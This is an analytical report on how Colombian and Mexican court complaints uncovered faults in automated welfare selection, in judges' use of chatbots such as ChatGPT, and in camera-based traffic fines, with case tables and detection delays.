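Three of these certificates showed scores below the cut-off of 30. The three women may still not have qualified, since their surveys may have been too old. But an old survey alone can't easily explain a gap of more than 36 points for one person. A missing record for someone whose score the city could confirm also suggests that the databases were not linking properly. The Court urged the Planning Department to review how it handled information. It did not find out what had caused the differences, or whether anyone had missed out on the benefit because of them. An auditor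 with access to both sets of records could have run the same comparison for every household on the register.

One woman's file contains what looks like a selection error. The agency said that she had missed the first list because her Sisbén III score was 35.44. Yet a Sisbén IV survey in November 2019 had already placed her household in A4, which the first phase accepted, and the agency said that it had used each person's most recent information. Its records show payments to her only from March 2022, starting with the programme's 24th. The 2019 result may not have reached the database by April 2020, which would explain the omission. The Court put the dates in a footnote and did not ask about them. (She told the Court that she had never received anything. It believed the payment records.)

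The Court's reasoning about the other women made such errors harder to see. It used the 2022 rules to explain why 16 of them were excluded. Ten had not had a Sisbén IV survey in time, and six were outside group A. But when the women filed in 2020, the programme also accepted groups B and C1 to C5 and low scores from Sisbén III. Two of the 16 held certificates with scores under 30, and the Court did not settle whether the original list had wrongly omitted them.

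### Rules that excluded families whatever their score

*Sentencia T-110 de 2024* (Corte Constitucional, 2024) concerns a mother in Puerto Colombia whom the Court calls Flor. She lived with her children in a house of tin, wood and plastic, and survived by sweeping shops and begging. Sisbén IV put the household in A1, but Familias en Acción never called her, and she filed a tutela on 4 July 2023. The Department for Social Prosperity answered that she had not registered by the deadline of 31 December 2022, a rule nobody had told her about. Flor replied that families do not apply, because the department sends each municipality a list. The municipality told the judge that she met the requirements, but on 18 July the judge ruled against her because she had not registered.

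The department gave a different explanation when the Constitutional Court asked for more detail. It wrote on 9 February 2024 that it had taken the household off the list because one son's identity document was a safe-conduct for refugees. In 2021 it had made what it called an operational decision to leave out any household where even one member held such a document, a foreign identity card or passport, or one of two kinds of migration permit. It had no database to confirm that people with these documents were alive and that their details were correct, and it wanted to avoid paying people who had died. Flor had been right about the list, and the year of advertising that the judge relied on could not have put her on it.

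This is the clearest system fault in the four cases. The filter removed a whole family in extreme poverty because of one document, and it applied to every other family on the register. The department's reason is open to doubt, because it had selected the same household for Ingreso Solidario and for a tax refund, both of which also pay cash. The tutela got the department to state the rule and the reason in writing, 220 days after Flor filed and more than two years after the department adopted the filter. Her case did not show how many other families had lost their place, though the department could presumably have counted them by searching its database.

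The 24 women's cases revealed another rule, that Ingreso Solidario paid whoever Sisbén listed as the head of the household. In one case this was the husband of a woman who said he was violent towards her. The Corte Constitucional recognised that the payment gave him more power over her. An auditor who checked only whether the money had reached an eligible household would have passed the file. Another woman said in 2020 that the partner who received the money no longer lived with her. The Court thought a survey that listed them together disproved this, but the survey took place in February 2022, 16 months after she filed.

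The women's main argument about the rules was that the programme ignored the situation of mothers who had lost informal work and had to stay at home with children or sick relatives. But in 2020 the Court had examined the emergency decree in abstract review and held that the government could select households by economic need alone. The 2023 panel followed this ruling and found that the agencies had violated no rights by applying the published criteria. It left the selection rules unchanged, but held that the Presidency had failed in its duties by having no separate programme for women in this position, and urged it to create one.

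The same ruling cites a simpler case from 2021, in which the Labour Ministry had never decided which Sisbén IV groups would qualify for a type of family pension. A missing threshold is about the easiest fault for a judge to recognise, because the agency has no rule to defend.

### A score that no court took apart

The most direct challenge to a Sisbén result came from a mother and son in Bogotá, aged 90 and 70. They said a fraud had ruined them, and they had lost their rented flat. Sisbén III had given them a very low score of 19.36. After a visit in August 2021, Sisbén IV placed them in C9, a category for households that are vulnerable but not poor. They later slept at Bogotá's airport for months. They said the C9 classification made them ineligible for a housing scheme that accepted households up to C8. They filed their complaint on 18 July 2023, and the Corte Constitucional issued *Sentencia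 T-308/24* on 29 July 2024.

The city's planning office had explained the C9 by listing what the two claimants had reported: they were elderly, rented a single room, owned no property, had no work, and had no income except an old-age subsidy. Most of these facts suggest poverty, so they do not explain the C9. One guess is that the calculation treated their rent of 900,000 pesos a month as a sign of income, but the office's answer gave them no way to check this. The office later wrote to them that the result comes from an automatic, objective and neutral calculation, not from a person's decision, but an automatic calculation that treats everyone alike can still put too much weight on rent.

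The Court did not have to settle this, because a new survey in February 2024 had moved the household up one level to C8. It held that the request for reclassification was therefore moot, and did not ask whether C8 was right for two people who lived on 260,000 pesos a month and occasional gifts. It did find that the city had violated their rights by not telling them about services for older people, some of which do not depend on Sisbén. This finding may well have been more useful to them than a better score, but it gave the Planning Department no reason to look at the formula.

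However, complaints had exposed a weakness in the formula before. In earlier cases summarised in the same ruling, the Corte Constitucional had found that the first three versions of Sisbén included no questions about illness or medical treatment. A new survey with the same questions could not help a sick person because it would produce the same result. The Court therefore developed two remedies. A judge can order the agency to put a person directly in the poorest category if they have a disability, need medical care they cannot pay for, and have gone without it because of a wrong classification. In other cases, a judge can order a new survey that takes all of the person's circumstances into account.

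Claimants could show this flaw by comparing their lives with the questionnaire, without seeing any code or weights. It is much harder to show that the questionnaire covers the right subjects but the formula gives one answer too much weight, because a household sees only its own result and has nothing to compare it with. An analyst would need data on many households with known incomes to test for this. The government replaced Sisbén III partly because the method relied on a few measures of living standards and missed people who were poor by income. It also found outdated and manipulated data. The Court attributes this diagnosis to a 2016 policy document.

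### Requests that nobody answered

Three of the 24 women had asked the city of Cali to survey them, but the city never did. Without a survey, they could not enter Ingreso Solidario. Cali told the Corte Constitucional that they had not asked, but the women had attached certificates of their requests to the tutela, and the Court criticised the city for its answer. By then the programme had ended, so the Court declared the harm irreversible and ordered Cali to carry out the surveys so the women could seek other benefits.

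This was the easiest fault in these cases to prove. Each woman needed only one dated document, and the judge did not need to understand the software. A random audit of Sisbén records would miss this error, however large the sample, because the three women had no records. To find it, an auditor would have to start from the city's list of requests, if the city kept one.

A tutela can also get an agency to answer a letter it has ignored. In December 2022 the mother and son in Bogotá asked the city's social services for emergency help. The city replied seven months later, the day after they filed the tutela. The Department for Social Prosperity answered the 24 women five days after they filed theirs, although in the first judge's view it still had until November to reply. Two cases are not enough to show that filing caused the replies. A reply can also reveal little. The department told the women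 that the programme was for people whom Sisbén identified as poor and who received no other transfer, and referred them to a website.

Some people could not make a request that the system would accept. The second judge in the Bogotá case held that the mother and son could not have a new survey because they had no fixed address, and surveyors visit people at home. The register was meant to find the poorest households, but it had trouble updating the records of people who had just lost their home. The judge also faulted the mother and son for waiting two years after the last survey. The Corte Constitucional disagreed and counted at least seven petitions that the mother and son had sent to different agencies during that time.

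### Why the first judges sided with the agencies

Seven lower-court rulings came before the four rulings of the Constitutional Court, and all seven went against the claimants.

| Case | Filed | First ruling | Constitutional Court | Main reasons of the lower courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-312/21 | 30 June 2020 | 16 July 2020 | 15 September 2021 | He had not registered for aid |
| T-159/23 | 16 October 2020 | 30 October 2020 | 16 May 2023 | The women did not meet the criteria and could ask for a new survey |
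| T-110/24 | 4 July 2023 | 18 July 2023 | 10 April 2024 | She had missed the registration period |
| T-308/24 | 18 July 2023 | 2 August 2023 | 29 July 2024 | The city had answered the requests, and the claimants had no fixed address |

The Constitutional Court selected these four cases, so the refusals in them do not show how often local judges refuse such claims. The vendor in Bucaramanga said that other neighbourhood presidents had won similar tutelas.

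The refusals show how a judge with little time reaches a decision. The first judge in the case of the 24 women refused an urgent order because the selection criteria were still unknown. Eleven days later, the same judge rejected the claim based on the agencies' account of the criteria and of each woman's data. Only one of the women appeared to qualify, and she had fallen outside the three million places. The judge reasoned that adding the others would violate the rights of households that met the criteria. That concern is fair when money is limited, but it assumes that the agency's data were correct, and the certificates in the same file gave reason to doubt this. The women argued on appeal that the judge had preferred outdated records to their actual situation, and the appeal court told them to ask for an update.

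In two cases the judges were also wrong about how the programme worked. They blamed the vendor for not signing up for aid, although Ingreso Solidario had no sign-up, and blamed Flor for not registering with a programme that had removed her from its list. Finding these errors did not require the source code. In Flor's case the Constitutional Court asked the department how families got into the programme and how it had called them, and received the explanation two weeks later. The first judge took two weeks over the whole case, which left little time for a second round of questions, but could have asked about this in the first.

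The 24 women had much more help than most claimants. Their complaint ran to at least 89 pages. The legal research organisation Dejusticia and a feminist economics group supported them on appeal, arguing that the list was out of date and the programme had no way to correct wrongful exclusions. Their file still took about 20 months to get from the appeal ruling of January 2021 to the Constitutional Court's register, a step that should take days. The Court asked the judicial disciplinary commission to investigate the delay. When the Court selected the case on 30 January 2023, Ingreso Solidario had been closed for a month.

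## Case records: judges who used chatbots

In the welfare cases, an agency ran the software and a judge had to decide whether it had treated someone fairly. In three other tutelas, the doubtful text came from the courts themselves. In the first, a judge pasted a chatbot's answers into his ruling and said so. In the second, a tribunal quoted precedents that did not contain the quoted words, but nobody established whether it had used AI. In the third, the draft conviction in Cali still contained a chatbot's offer to write more. The software in the first case, and apparently in the third, was generative AI, which writes new text in response to an instruction.

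### A judge who disclosed his use of ChatGPT

On 31 August 2022 a mother in Cartagena, whom the Constitutional Court calls Blanca, asked her health insurer to stop charging fees for her autistic son's treatment. When she did not get the exemption, she filed a tutela, in which she also asked for transport to his therapies and a general order covering all his care. A municipal judge granted the exemption and the transport on 7 December. The insurer appealed, and the case went to a labour judge, according to a guide by the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024), which administers Colombia's courts. He upheld the ruling on 30 January 2023.

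The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* reproduces the unusual part of his decision. He had already concluded from an earlier case about a child in a similar position that the fees were a barrier to care. He then asked ChatGPT 3.5, the free version of OpenAI's chatbot at the time, four questions and copied the questions and answers into the ruling. He asked whether an autistic minor is exempt from fees for therapy, whether judges should grant tutelas in such cases, whether the fees are a barrier to care, and whether the Constitutional Court had ruled favourably in similar cases. The answers supported him, although the second added that each case depends on its facts.

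The judge wrote that he wanted to save drafting time and had checked the information. But the chatbot cited Law 1753 of 2015 as the source of the exemption. That law is the national development plan for 2014 to 2018, and the exemption comes from other rules. The boy was entitled to the exemption anyway, so the mistake did not change the result.

A selection chamber of the Constitutional Court declined the case on 28 April 2023, even though the ruling named ChatGPT. Two of the Court's judges and the ombudsman's office then filed insistences, which are formal requests to reconsider, and another chamber took the case because the issue was new. The panel questioned the judge under oath and sought opinions from universities, public bodies, OpenAI and civil society groups. One of these groups, Karisma (2024), treated the ruling as part of a wider move to digitise the courts.

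On 8 March 2024 the office of the judge in charge of the case ran its own test of ChatGPT, using the labour judge's questions. The answers varied depending on whether the user claimed to be a judge, a student, or neither. The Court concluded that copying out questions and answers was only a partial disclosure, because a reader also needs to know what context the user supplied. The test came 13 months after the ruling, so it is weak evidence of what the chatbot would have answered in January 2023.

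On 2 August 2024 the Court held that the labour judge had not violated due process, because he had made his decision before he consulted the chatbot. It relied on his sworn statement and on the order of the ruling, in which the legal reasoning comes first. That order proves little, since a judge can write a ruling in a different order from the one in which he reasoned. It matters more that the reasoning would be complete without the chatbot's answers.

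The Court nevertheless called the use improper. The judge met the duty of privacy because he entered no personal data, but he did not fully meet the duties of transparency and responsibility. The Court also said that judges may not ask a general chatbot how to resolve a case, which rules out at least his second question.

The detection delay was 550 days, counted from the labour judge's ruling to the first official finding that he had misused the tool. Selecting the case took the first 138 days, and the panel's work took the other 412. Anyone who opened the ruling could see the chatbot's answers from the first day, so the delay measures how long the courts took to judge a known practice and is weak evidence of how quickly they can find a hidden one.

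The review also found two ordinary failures that mattered more to the family. When the Court asked Blanca how the order was working, she said that clinics still tried to charge her because the insurer had not told them about the exemption. The insurer was also paying for transport to therapies but not to specialists. The Court ordered the insurer to fix both problems.

### The rules that followed

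The Court gave its ruling inter comunis effect, set out twelve principles for judges who use AI, and gave the Higher Council of the Judiciary (Consejo Superior de la Judicatura) four months to issue guidance. The Council sent the ruling to judicial staff throughout the country with *Circular PCSJC24-37* of 23 September 2024. Its *Agreement PCSJA24-12243* of 16 December 2024 contains the rules and binds judges and court employees.

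The agreement sorts uses of AI by risk. Staff can use it fairly freely to write emails, translate documents or schedule hearings. If they use it to search for case law or summarise judgments, they must review the results in detail. Summaries of testimony and help with the reasons for a decision call for special care over transparency, accountability and privacy. Staff may not use AI to assess evidence or solve the legal problem in a case, and they must avoid the free versions of general chatbots. It may be hard to separate summarising testimony from assessing it, because a summary involves choosing what matters.

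Anyone who uses generative AI in work that affects a decision must record the tool, the model, the company, the date, the purpose and the prompts. They must also mark the passages the tool produced. The Cartagena judge met part of this standard nearly two years before it was introduced.

The agreement can miss failures because it relies on disclosure by the people who have the most to lose from it. Staff must report suspected malfunctions, and the Council's technology unit must periodically collect information on how staff use the tools. But the agreement does not require anyone to check the citations in a sample of rulings. Gutiérrez and Peralta (2025), in *Usos, percepciones y gobernanza de los sistemas de inteligencia artificial*, report that staff are still unsure which uses they have to declare, and when and where to declare them.

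### Quotations that the precedents did not contain

A creditor in Sincelejo had a court judgment from March 2021 that allowed her to keep collecting a debt, but nothing happened in the case after January 2022. A judge can close such a case after two years without activity. At 9:37 a.m. on 11 July 2024, the creditor asked the court to seize money that the debtor earned from the mayor's office. At 3:08 p.m., the debtor asked the court to close the case. The first judge refused. On 25 August 2025, the regional tribunal reversed that decision, reasoning that a request made after the two-year period had ended could not interrupt it.

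The creditor filed a tutela against the tribunal, arguing that her request had interrupted the period because it arrived before the debtor's. In *STC17832-2025* (2025), the judges of the Corte Suprema de Justicia report that they looked up the two precedents the tribunal had quoted. Both were real Supreme Court decisions about closing inactive cases, but neither contained the quoted words.

One of the quotations resembled a real passage. That passage said that "any action" could interrupt the period, but only if it helped settle the dispute or began the steps needed to enforce the claimant's rights. The tribunal's version kept this condition but omitted the broad opening. The other quotation said that an action taken after the deadline has no effect, which was the point in dispute. Nothing like it appeared in the decision the tribunal cited.

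The Supreme Court annulled the order on 5 November 2025, a detection delay of 72 days. The false quotations were the tribunal's only real support for its conclusion, so the Court told it to decide again within 48 hours. The Court did not say how to interpret the disputed deadline, so the tribunal could still rule against the creditor if it gave genuine reasons.

The Supreme Court did not find that anyone had used AI in this case. It quoted at length from T-323/24 on "hallucinations", the false statements that chatbots produce, to explain the duty to check sources, which it said applies in every context. Invented quotations attached to real case numbers are a familiar chatbot error, but a clerk could have made the same mistake by paraphrasing from memory and adding quotation marks, or by copying from another faulty order. The quotation that resembles a real passage fits these explanations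 about as well as it fits chatbot use.

The tribunal defended its order as lawful, and the judgment does not record anyone asking it where the quotations came from. The case is therefore good evidence that a tutela can expose false quotations, but only weak evidence of AI use.

The Supreme Court ordered the judiciary to circulate its judgment but did not order a check of the tribunal's other decisions. An auditor could run such a check cheaply with a program that looks up every quoted sentence in the Supreme Court's public database and lists those that do not appear there. The program would catch false quotations whether a person or a chatbot wrote them, including in cases that nobody contested.

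### The chatbot's words in the Cali draft

The evidence of chatbot use is much stronger in the Cali case. The defendant argued that the judge had already made up her mind. The two trial courts answered that an employee had prepared the draft, that the judge had not reviewed it, and that it did not assess the evidence. The Corte Suprema de Justicia read it and disagreed, because the draft reproduced testimony from both sides, treated guilt as proved beyond doubt, and described the closing hearings as if they had already taken place.

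A passage after the victim's testimony thanked someone for sharing it and introduced a structured analysis of how useful it was for a conviction. The analysis covered the witness's credibility, the support from other evidence and the standard of proof. The passage ended with an offer to write more. The Supreme Court inferred from the passage that someone had used a chatbot, and held that such use went far beyond what the Council's rules permit.

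The Court did not identify the tool or the person who had used it. The wording suggests that someone had pasted a victim's testimony into the tool, which was perhaps a commercial service. The rules forbid staff to enter confidential information into tools that keep or share it, but the Court did not examine whether this had happened. Nor did it determine whether the analysis would have stayed in the final conviction.

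The discussion of AI comes at the end of the judgment, after the Court had decided to move the trial. The defendant would have won even if the employee had written the whole draft without AI. The detection delay was longer than the 74 days between the hearing and the ruling, because the draft was already in the file by the hearing. The judgment does not give the date when the employee uploaded it.

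### Did the claimants complain about AI?

These records suggest a pattern in which the claimant complains about something other than AI, and the reviewing court finds the AI problem by reading the file. The three cases fit this pattern to different degrees.

| Case | What the claimant complained of | How the problem came to light | What the court found | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-323/24 | Medical fees, transport and treatment | The judge disclosed it in his ruling | Improper use of ChatGPT, but a valid ruling | 550 days |
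| STC17832-2025 | The tribunal's view of a deadline | The Supreme Court looked up the precedents | False quotations, cause unknown | 72 days |
| STP21973-2025 | A judge who had decided too early | The Supreme Court read the draft | Apparent use of AI to assess evidence | At least 74 days |

As far as the judgments show, the first half of the pattern holds in all three cases. Blanca could not have complained about ChatGPT in her tutela, because the judge consulted it only after she had filed. She also had little reason to object to a ruling in her favour. In the other two cases, the Supreme Court summarises the claimants' arguments briefly and may have left something out. The defence lawyers in Cali had read the same draft and could easily have noticed the chatbot's offer, but they may have thought a signed conviction was the better argument.

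The second half is clear only in Cali. In Cartagena the practice had already been disclosed, and the Court examined it on its own initiative. In Sincelejo the judges found false quotations but did not decide where they came from.

Three cases are also too few to establish a general rule. They attracted attention because a high court wrote about AI. If a litigant accused a judge of using a chatbot and a local court dismissed the accusation in a sentence, the case would be much harder to find. A fair test would need a sample of tutelas against court decisions that includes unsuccessful tutelas.

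Still, there is good reason to expect the pattern, because people who lose in court often contest the ruling whether or not they suspect a chatbot, and a second judge can then see an AI error that they missed. The chance of detection depends on how often people contest rulings for any reason and how often the next judge checks the text. If 1,000 rulings contained an invented quotation, the losing side contested 5% of them, and one reviewing judge in ten looked up the quotations, the courts would find five of the 1,000.

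The Cali case suggests that judges can miss even obvious signs. The regional tribunal that refused the tutela in October considered the same draft, but the Supreme Court's summary of the tribunal's ruling mentions no concern about AI. In T-323/24 the Constitutional Court warned that AI use had come to light only when judges declared it themselves, so there could be many more cases. In Cali it came to light because someone had forgotten to delete a few sentences, and this kind of detection mostly catches careless users.

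Individual complaints are also poor at finding chatbot errors in rulings that favour the claimant. Neither side had a further ordinary appeal after the one in Cartagena, and the case reached the Constitutional Court only because every tutela ruling goes there automatically. Ordinary lawsuits are not sent to a higher court automatically, so if the losing side gives up, no higher court reviews the chatbot error.

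### Cases in Argentina and Spain

Courts elsewhere have found traces of chatbot use without a constitutional complaint. In October 2025, an appeal court in the Argentine province of Chubut annulled a criminal conviction on an ordinary appeal because the judgment still contained a chatbot's note that its text was ready to copy and paste. The evidence was of the same kind as in Cali. In 2026, a judge in Spain faced disciplinary proceedings over AI use.

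Any procedure that makes a second person read a ruling closely can therefore find such errors, not just the tutela. The tutela's advantages in the two Supreme Court cases were that it was still available after the claimants had used up their ordinary remedies and that it produced an answer within weeks. Disciplinary proceedings have a different advantage, because an investigator who suspects a judge of relying on a chatbot can look at that judge's other rulings.

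### What the surveys of court staff measure

Three surveys from 2024 show that many more people in Colombia's courts use AI than these rulings reveal. Gutiérrez and Peralta analysed all three. They ran two of them, at the start and end of a 50-hour AI course for court staff, and the Higher Council ran the third.

| | Start of course | End of course | Higher Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,391 | 824 | 3,152 |
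| Had used AI for work | 34.4% | 55.8% | 29.1% |
| Used free versions | 79% | 85% | 42% |

About a third of the staff used AI at work before any training. Most people on the course relied on free versions, but well under half did in the Council's larger survey. Gutiérrez and Peralta suggest that licensed tools supplied by the Council may explain part of the difference. Many people used AI only occasionally. At the start of the course, 10.5% used it for work every day or every week.

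Neither group was a random sample of Colombia's roughly 38,000 court staff. People had volunteered for the course, so they were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. The Council's survey reached more than 8% of staff and has a stated margin of error of 1.67 percentage points, but that margin covers only chance error, not the bias that would result if AI users were more willing to answer. The rise in use after the course is also uncertain, because only 58% of those enrolled answered the final survey and the researchers could not match each person's two sets of answers.

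None of these figures is an error rate, because the surveys counted people rather than rulings. If 29.1% of all staff had used AI, that would be about 11,000 people, but comparing that number with three court cases would not show how often AI goes wrong. Only about a third of the respondents were judges, and someone who had once asked a chatbot to correct an email counted as a user. The surveys also predate the Council's rules, whereas the false quotations and the Cali draft came to light in 2025. And respondents could not have reported errors they had not noticed.

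The surveys are more useful for showing where to look for failures. The most common use among course participants was searching for case law, which is also the use most likely to put an invented precedent into a ruling. The share who reported it was 59% both before and after the training, even though the course stressed the limits of chatbots. Gutiérrez and Peralta conclude that the judiciary cannot rely on training alone.

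To estimate an error rate, an auditor would have to draw rulings at random, look up every quotation and count the false ones. The auditor would then have to ask the court where each false quotation came from, since the Sincelejo case shows that the quotation alone is not enough to tell. Even this audit would miss a judge who let a chatbot assess the evidence and then rewrote the answer in their own words. To find that, an auditor would need the record of prompts that the Council's rules require, and a judge who had broken the rules probably would not have kept one.

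## Case records: automated fines and penalties

Records from Colombia, Mexico and Australia only partly support the expectation that penalties produce more complaints than invented quotations or benefits that never arrive. A fine is easier to notice than a chatbot's part in writing a court ruling, because an official will eventually try to collect it. But some people learned of a penalty months after they could have contested it in the ordinary way, and those who knew about a loss did not necessarily know what was wrong with the decision.

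### The five steps of a camera fine

An automated penalty usually involves detecting an offence, identifying a person, notifying them, deciding on the penalty and enforcing it. The Corte Constitucional de Colombia's *Sentencia C-038/20* (2020) quotes the procedure that a 2017 law set for traffic cameras. Together with the general traffic code, that procedure works roughly as follows.

| Step | What happens | What the owner might complain about |
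|---|---|---|
| Detection | A camera records an offence and the traffic authority validates the ticket | The measurement was wrong |
| Identification | The authority finds the vehicle's owner in a national register | Someone else was driving |
| Notice | The authority sends the ticket and the evidence within three working days of validating it | Nothing arrived, or the evidence was missing |
| Decision | The owner has 11 working days from delivery to appear, and an official rules at a public hearing | There was no hearing, or no proof of who was driving |
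| Enforcement | The fine appears in Simit, the national register of traffic fines, and the authority orders payment | The authority is collecting an invalid fine |

A speed camera is a simple technology that compares a vehicle's measured speed with a limit. The law makes officials responsible for validating the ticket and imposing the fine. But if the owner does not appear at the hearing, the official may have little to consider except what the camera recorded, so the hearing can add much less human judgement than the law suggests.

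A tutela can in principle challenge any step, but most of the claims described here concern notice, the driver's identity or the hearing. An owner who hears of a ticket months later is unlikely to remember how fast the car was going and could not test the camera, but an auditor could check it against a calibrated device.

Notifying the owner is the weakest step. Owners must keep their address in the register up to date. If they don't, the authority sends the ticket to the old address and treats them as notified of every later decision. An owner with an outdated address can therefore miss both the ticket and the hearing.

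### Owners who found out months later

The Corte Constitucional de Colombia's *Sentencia T-051/16* (2016) concerns three women whose cars had set off speed cameras under an earlier version of these rules. All three won before a local judge but lost when the Constitutional Court reviewed their cases.

| | Medellín owner | First Arjona owner | Second Arjona owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offence recorded | 16 August 2013 | 26 and 27 June 2014 | 29 June 2014 |
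| Fine imposed | 31 January 2014 | 30 September 2014 | 15 September 2014 |
| How she found out | From Simit, "some time later" | By letter, 19 February 2015 | While selling the car, 3 April 2015 |
| Tutela filed | 18 June 2015 | 21 May 2015 | 21 May 2015 |
| Local judge annulled the fine | 2 July 2015 | 18 June 2015 | 3 June 2015 |
| Constitutional Court, 10 February 2016 | Too late, and no violation | Violation, but another remedy existed | Violation, but another remedy existed |

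In Medellín, the postal company had twice found the owner's address closed. The city then posted notices on its board and website, which satisfied the law even though few drivers would look there. The Court also held that the owner had given no reason for waiting so long to file.

The first Arjona owner had a much stronger case. The traffic office said the courier had returned her tickets because of a wrong address, but it had no proof of this, and its later letters had reached her. It also blamed her for not requesting a hearing, although the law requires a hearing whether or not the owner asks for one. An office that misunderstands this rule has probably made the same mistake with other drivers. The Court called the office's conduct negligent but ordered it only to answer her request for proof of delivery.

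The second Arjona owner said she had received no notice, but the file contained a signed delivery slip. There was no proof that the office had enclosed the evidence of the offence, as the law required. Her complaint therefore uncovered a real fault, though not quite the one she had described. The office added that its images left out the driver to protect privacy, so they could not show who had been driving.

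The two Arjona owners learned of their fines 238 and 278 days after the first recorded offence. Local judges decided their tutelas only 28 and 13 days after filing, but the owners could not file until they knew about the fines.

The Constitutional Court told both women to bring an ordinary lawsuit for annulment because it saw no risk of irreparable harm. It considered this route still open because the lack of proper notice had prevented them from using the traffic office's own appeals. But such a lawsuit normally has a four-month deadline, and by then more than ten months had passed since either woman learned of her fine. For most of that time, the local rulings had given them no reason to sue. If another judge counted the four months from the day they found out, both would be too late. Even without the deadline problem, few people would sue over a fine of 308,000 pesos.

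The Court found a violation of due process in both Arjona cases but formally denied protection of that right. A researcher who recorded only the formal result would count two confirmed failures as false alarms.

Local judges have refused similar claims. In the Rama Judicial's *Sentencia Tutela No. 158 de 2020* (2020), a Medellín judge refused a tutela from an owner who said she had received no notice of five tickets. According to another Rama Judicial ruling, a Medellín claimant who said he had learned of his tickets at a job interview also lost. According to a Rama Judicial appeal file, a first-instance judge ruled in 2024 that a man's tutela was inadmissible. He had found two tickets on Simit months after the events.

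Other owners have had more success. In 2021, a Bogotá judge granted a tutela over two tickets from 2019. In 2023, another Bogotá judge refused to annul a fine but protected the owner's right to an answer. Both cases appear in the records of the Rama Judicial.

We do not know how often courts send owners to the ordinary remedies. We cannot estimate it from these few rulings, because a search for refusals will mostly find refusals.

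### Owners who could not get a hearing

Some owners knew about their ticket in time but said they could not book a hearing. In 2021 a Bogotá court joined nine tutelas of this kind, listed in the Rama Judicial's *Acción de Tutela No. 11001-4189-039-2021-01821-00*. The owners said they had called the city's telephone line without success.

A year later, a lawyer for the legal-services firm Juzto told another Bogotá court that the booking platform had no free slots. According to the lawyer's account in a ruling from the Rama Judicial, the firm had sent the city hundreds of written requests to avoid filing hundreds of tutelas. If the platform had no free slots, the fault affected everyone who wanted to contest a ticket, and many similar complaints should have been a good way to find it.

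In the Rama Judicial's *Acción de Tutela # 11001-40-88-060-2022-0038-00*, the city disputed the firm's evidence, saying that the recordings concerned other people and that the firm had already used the same screenshots in other tutelas. A hundred complaints that rely on the same screenshots provide much less evidence than a hundred that each have their own. But a platform with no free slots would show every customer the same screen, so the repetition does not prove that the complaint was unfounded.

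The city's booking records could have settled the question by showing how many people wanted a hearing and how many slots there were. But a judge can decide such a case without asking for those records. In May 2022, the Juzgado Cincuenta y Siete Civil Municipal refused a claim by one of the firm's clients because another remedy existed (*Acción de Tutela No. 11001-40-03-057-2022-00466-00*, 2022).

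### The challenge to owners' liability

The best-known Colombian ruling on camera fines came through abstract review, not from any of these complaints. A citizen had asked the Constitutional Court to strike down a paragraph of the 2017 law that made a vehicle's owner jointly liable with the driver.

The Court agreed with him on 6 February 2020, but the cameras could stay in use. The Corte Constitucional de Colombia's *Comunicado No. 06* (2020) explains that the state must prove that the person it punishes took part in the offence and was at fault. The paragraph he challenged did not require this, and some vehicle owners are companies, which cannot drive.

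The problem was identifying the driver, because the register shows only who owns the car. More accurate speed measurement would not have solved it. The Corte Constitucional de Colombia had already struck down a rule in 2003 that fined owners who failed to appear. Its *Sentencia C-980/10* (2010) allowed authorities to notify owners by mail but rejected automatic liability.

Complaints had also reached Congress. The Court's 2020 judgment quotes a 2015 Senate report, which noted that most of the complaints concerned fines imposed on the registered owner regardless of fault. The complaints made the failure known to legislators who could correct it, but two years later Congress passed the joint liability paragraph, an ambiguous rule that left the failure in place.

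The ruling came almost 31 months after the law, partly because the Court suspended the case until February 2019. That is slower than a tutela, but the ruling applied to every owner. Three judges and a substitute judge dissented. Some of them would have kept joint liability for the payment itself, with an exception for stolen cars. Their objection is reasonable because making owners pay is a practical way to enforce speed limits when the driver is unknown. It also shows that the dispute was about how the law should assign responsibility, and only indirectly about a technical error.

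Colombia's national audit office also took part, telling the Court that cameras often cannot identify the driver and that this justified bringing the owner into the procedure, although only the offender could be punished. It asked the Court to dismiss the challenge or uphold the paragraph. Its submission was a legal opinion rather than an audit finding, so it is only weak evidence of what an examination of actual fines would have found.

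Individual owners soon cited ruling C-038/20. One woman in Soacha argued that she could not drive and had no licence, according to an appeal decision from the Rama Judicial. But the favourable ruling did not remove the barrier to filing a tutela, and in 2021 a Medellín judge found a claim based on it inadmissible, in a case on file with the Rama Judicial.

In *Sentencia C-321/22* (2022), the Corte Constitucional de Colombia later upheld a different rule about owners' duties, on the understanding that authorities cannot punish an owner automatically and must prove responsibility in each case. Ámbito Jurídico (2023) stresses that the two rulings dealt with different provisions, so the second did not simply reverse the first. Ospina Garzón criticizes the 2022 ruling in *La obligación solidaria para el pago de las multas*, arguing that the Court finally fell into a trap.

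### Photo fines and blocked invoices in Mexico

Vehicle owners in Mexico have used the amparo to challenge photo fines, with mixed results. Cisneros Ramírez (2018) reports in *La imposición de sanciones de tránsito a través del Sistema Integral* that the Supreme Court held on 2 May 2018 that Mexico City's system did not violate the right to be heard. According to IDC Online (2025), a federal court later found that the technology could not identify the driver and that the rules lacked an effective way to notify offenders in time.

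The two courts examined some of the same articles of the traffic regulations, but not exactly the same legal question. The later finding is close to the Colombian one, and it came from an amparo rather than abstract review. This is some evidence that an individual case can expose a fault in identification when the judge reaches the merits. A camera detected the offences in both Mexican cases, but it is unclear how closely an official checked each fine.

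An owner who learns of a fine late may also lose the chance to file. Mexican courts disagreed about fines handed to a driver who was not the owner. El Cronista reports that the Supreme Court resolved the conflict by holding that the time limit for an owner's amparo runs from the day the owner learns of the fine. These tickets were apparently handed over in person, so the case was probably not about cameras, but the rule would still help an owner in the position of the two women from Arjona.

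The second group of Mexican cases concerns digital seal certificates, which businesses need to issue electronic invoices. When the tax authority cancels a certificate, the business notices almost at once because it can no longer invoice its customers. Noticing early was of limited use, however, because a binding Supreme Court rule published by the Semanario Judicial de la Federación (2017) barred judges from provisionally suspending the cancellation. A business could file an amparo immediately and still be unable to invoice while the case was pending.

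It was also unclear which court should hear these disputes. Federal courts disagreed about whether the ordinary administrative court could do so, and the Supreme Court took up the conflict, according to the Semanario Judicial de la Federación (2018).

These rulings applied an older version of the law. Contadores México describes a more gradual procedure for businesses suspected of deducting invoices for fake transactions. These businesses have 30 working days to show that they received the goods or services, or to correct their taxes. If they do neither, the authority can restrict the certificate temporarily. It cancels the certificate only if a further procedure does not resolve the problem.

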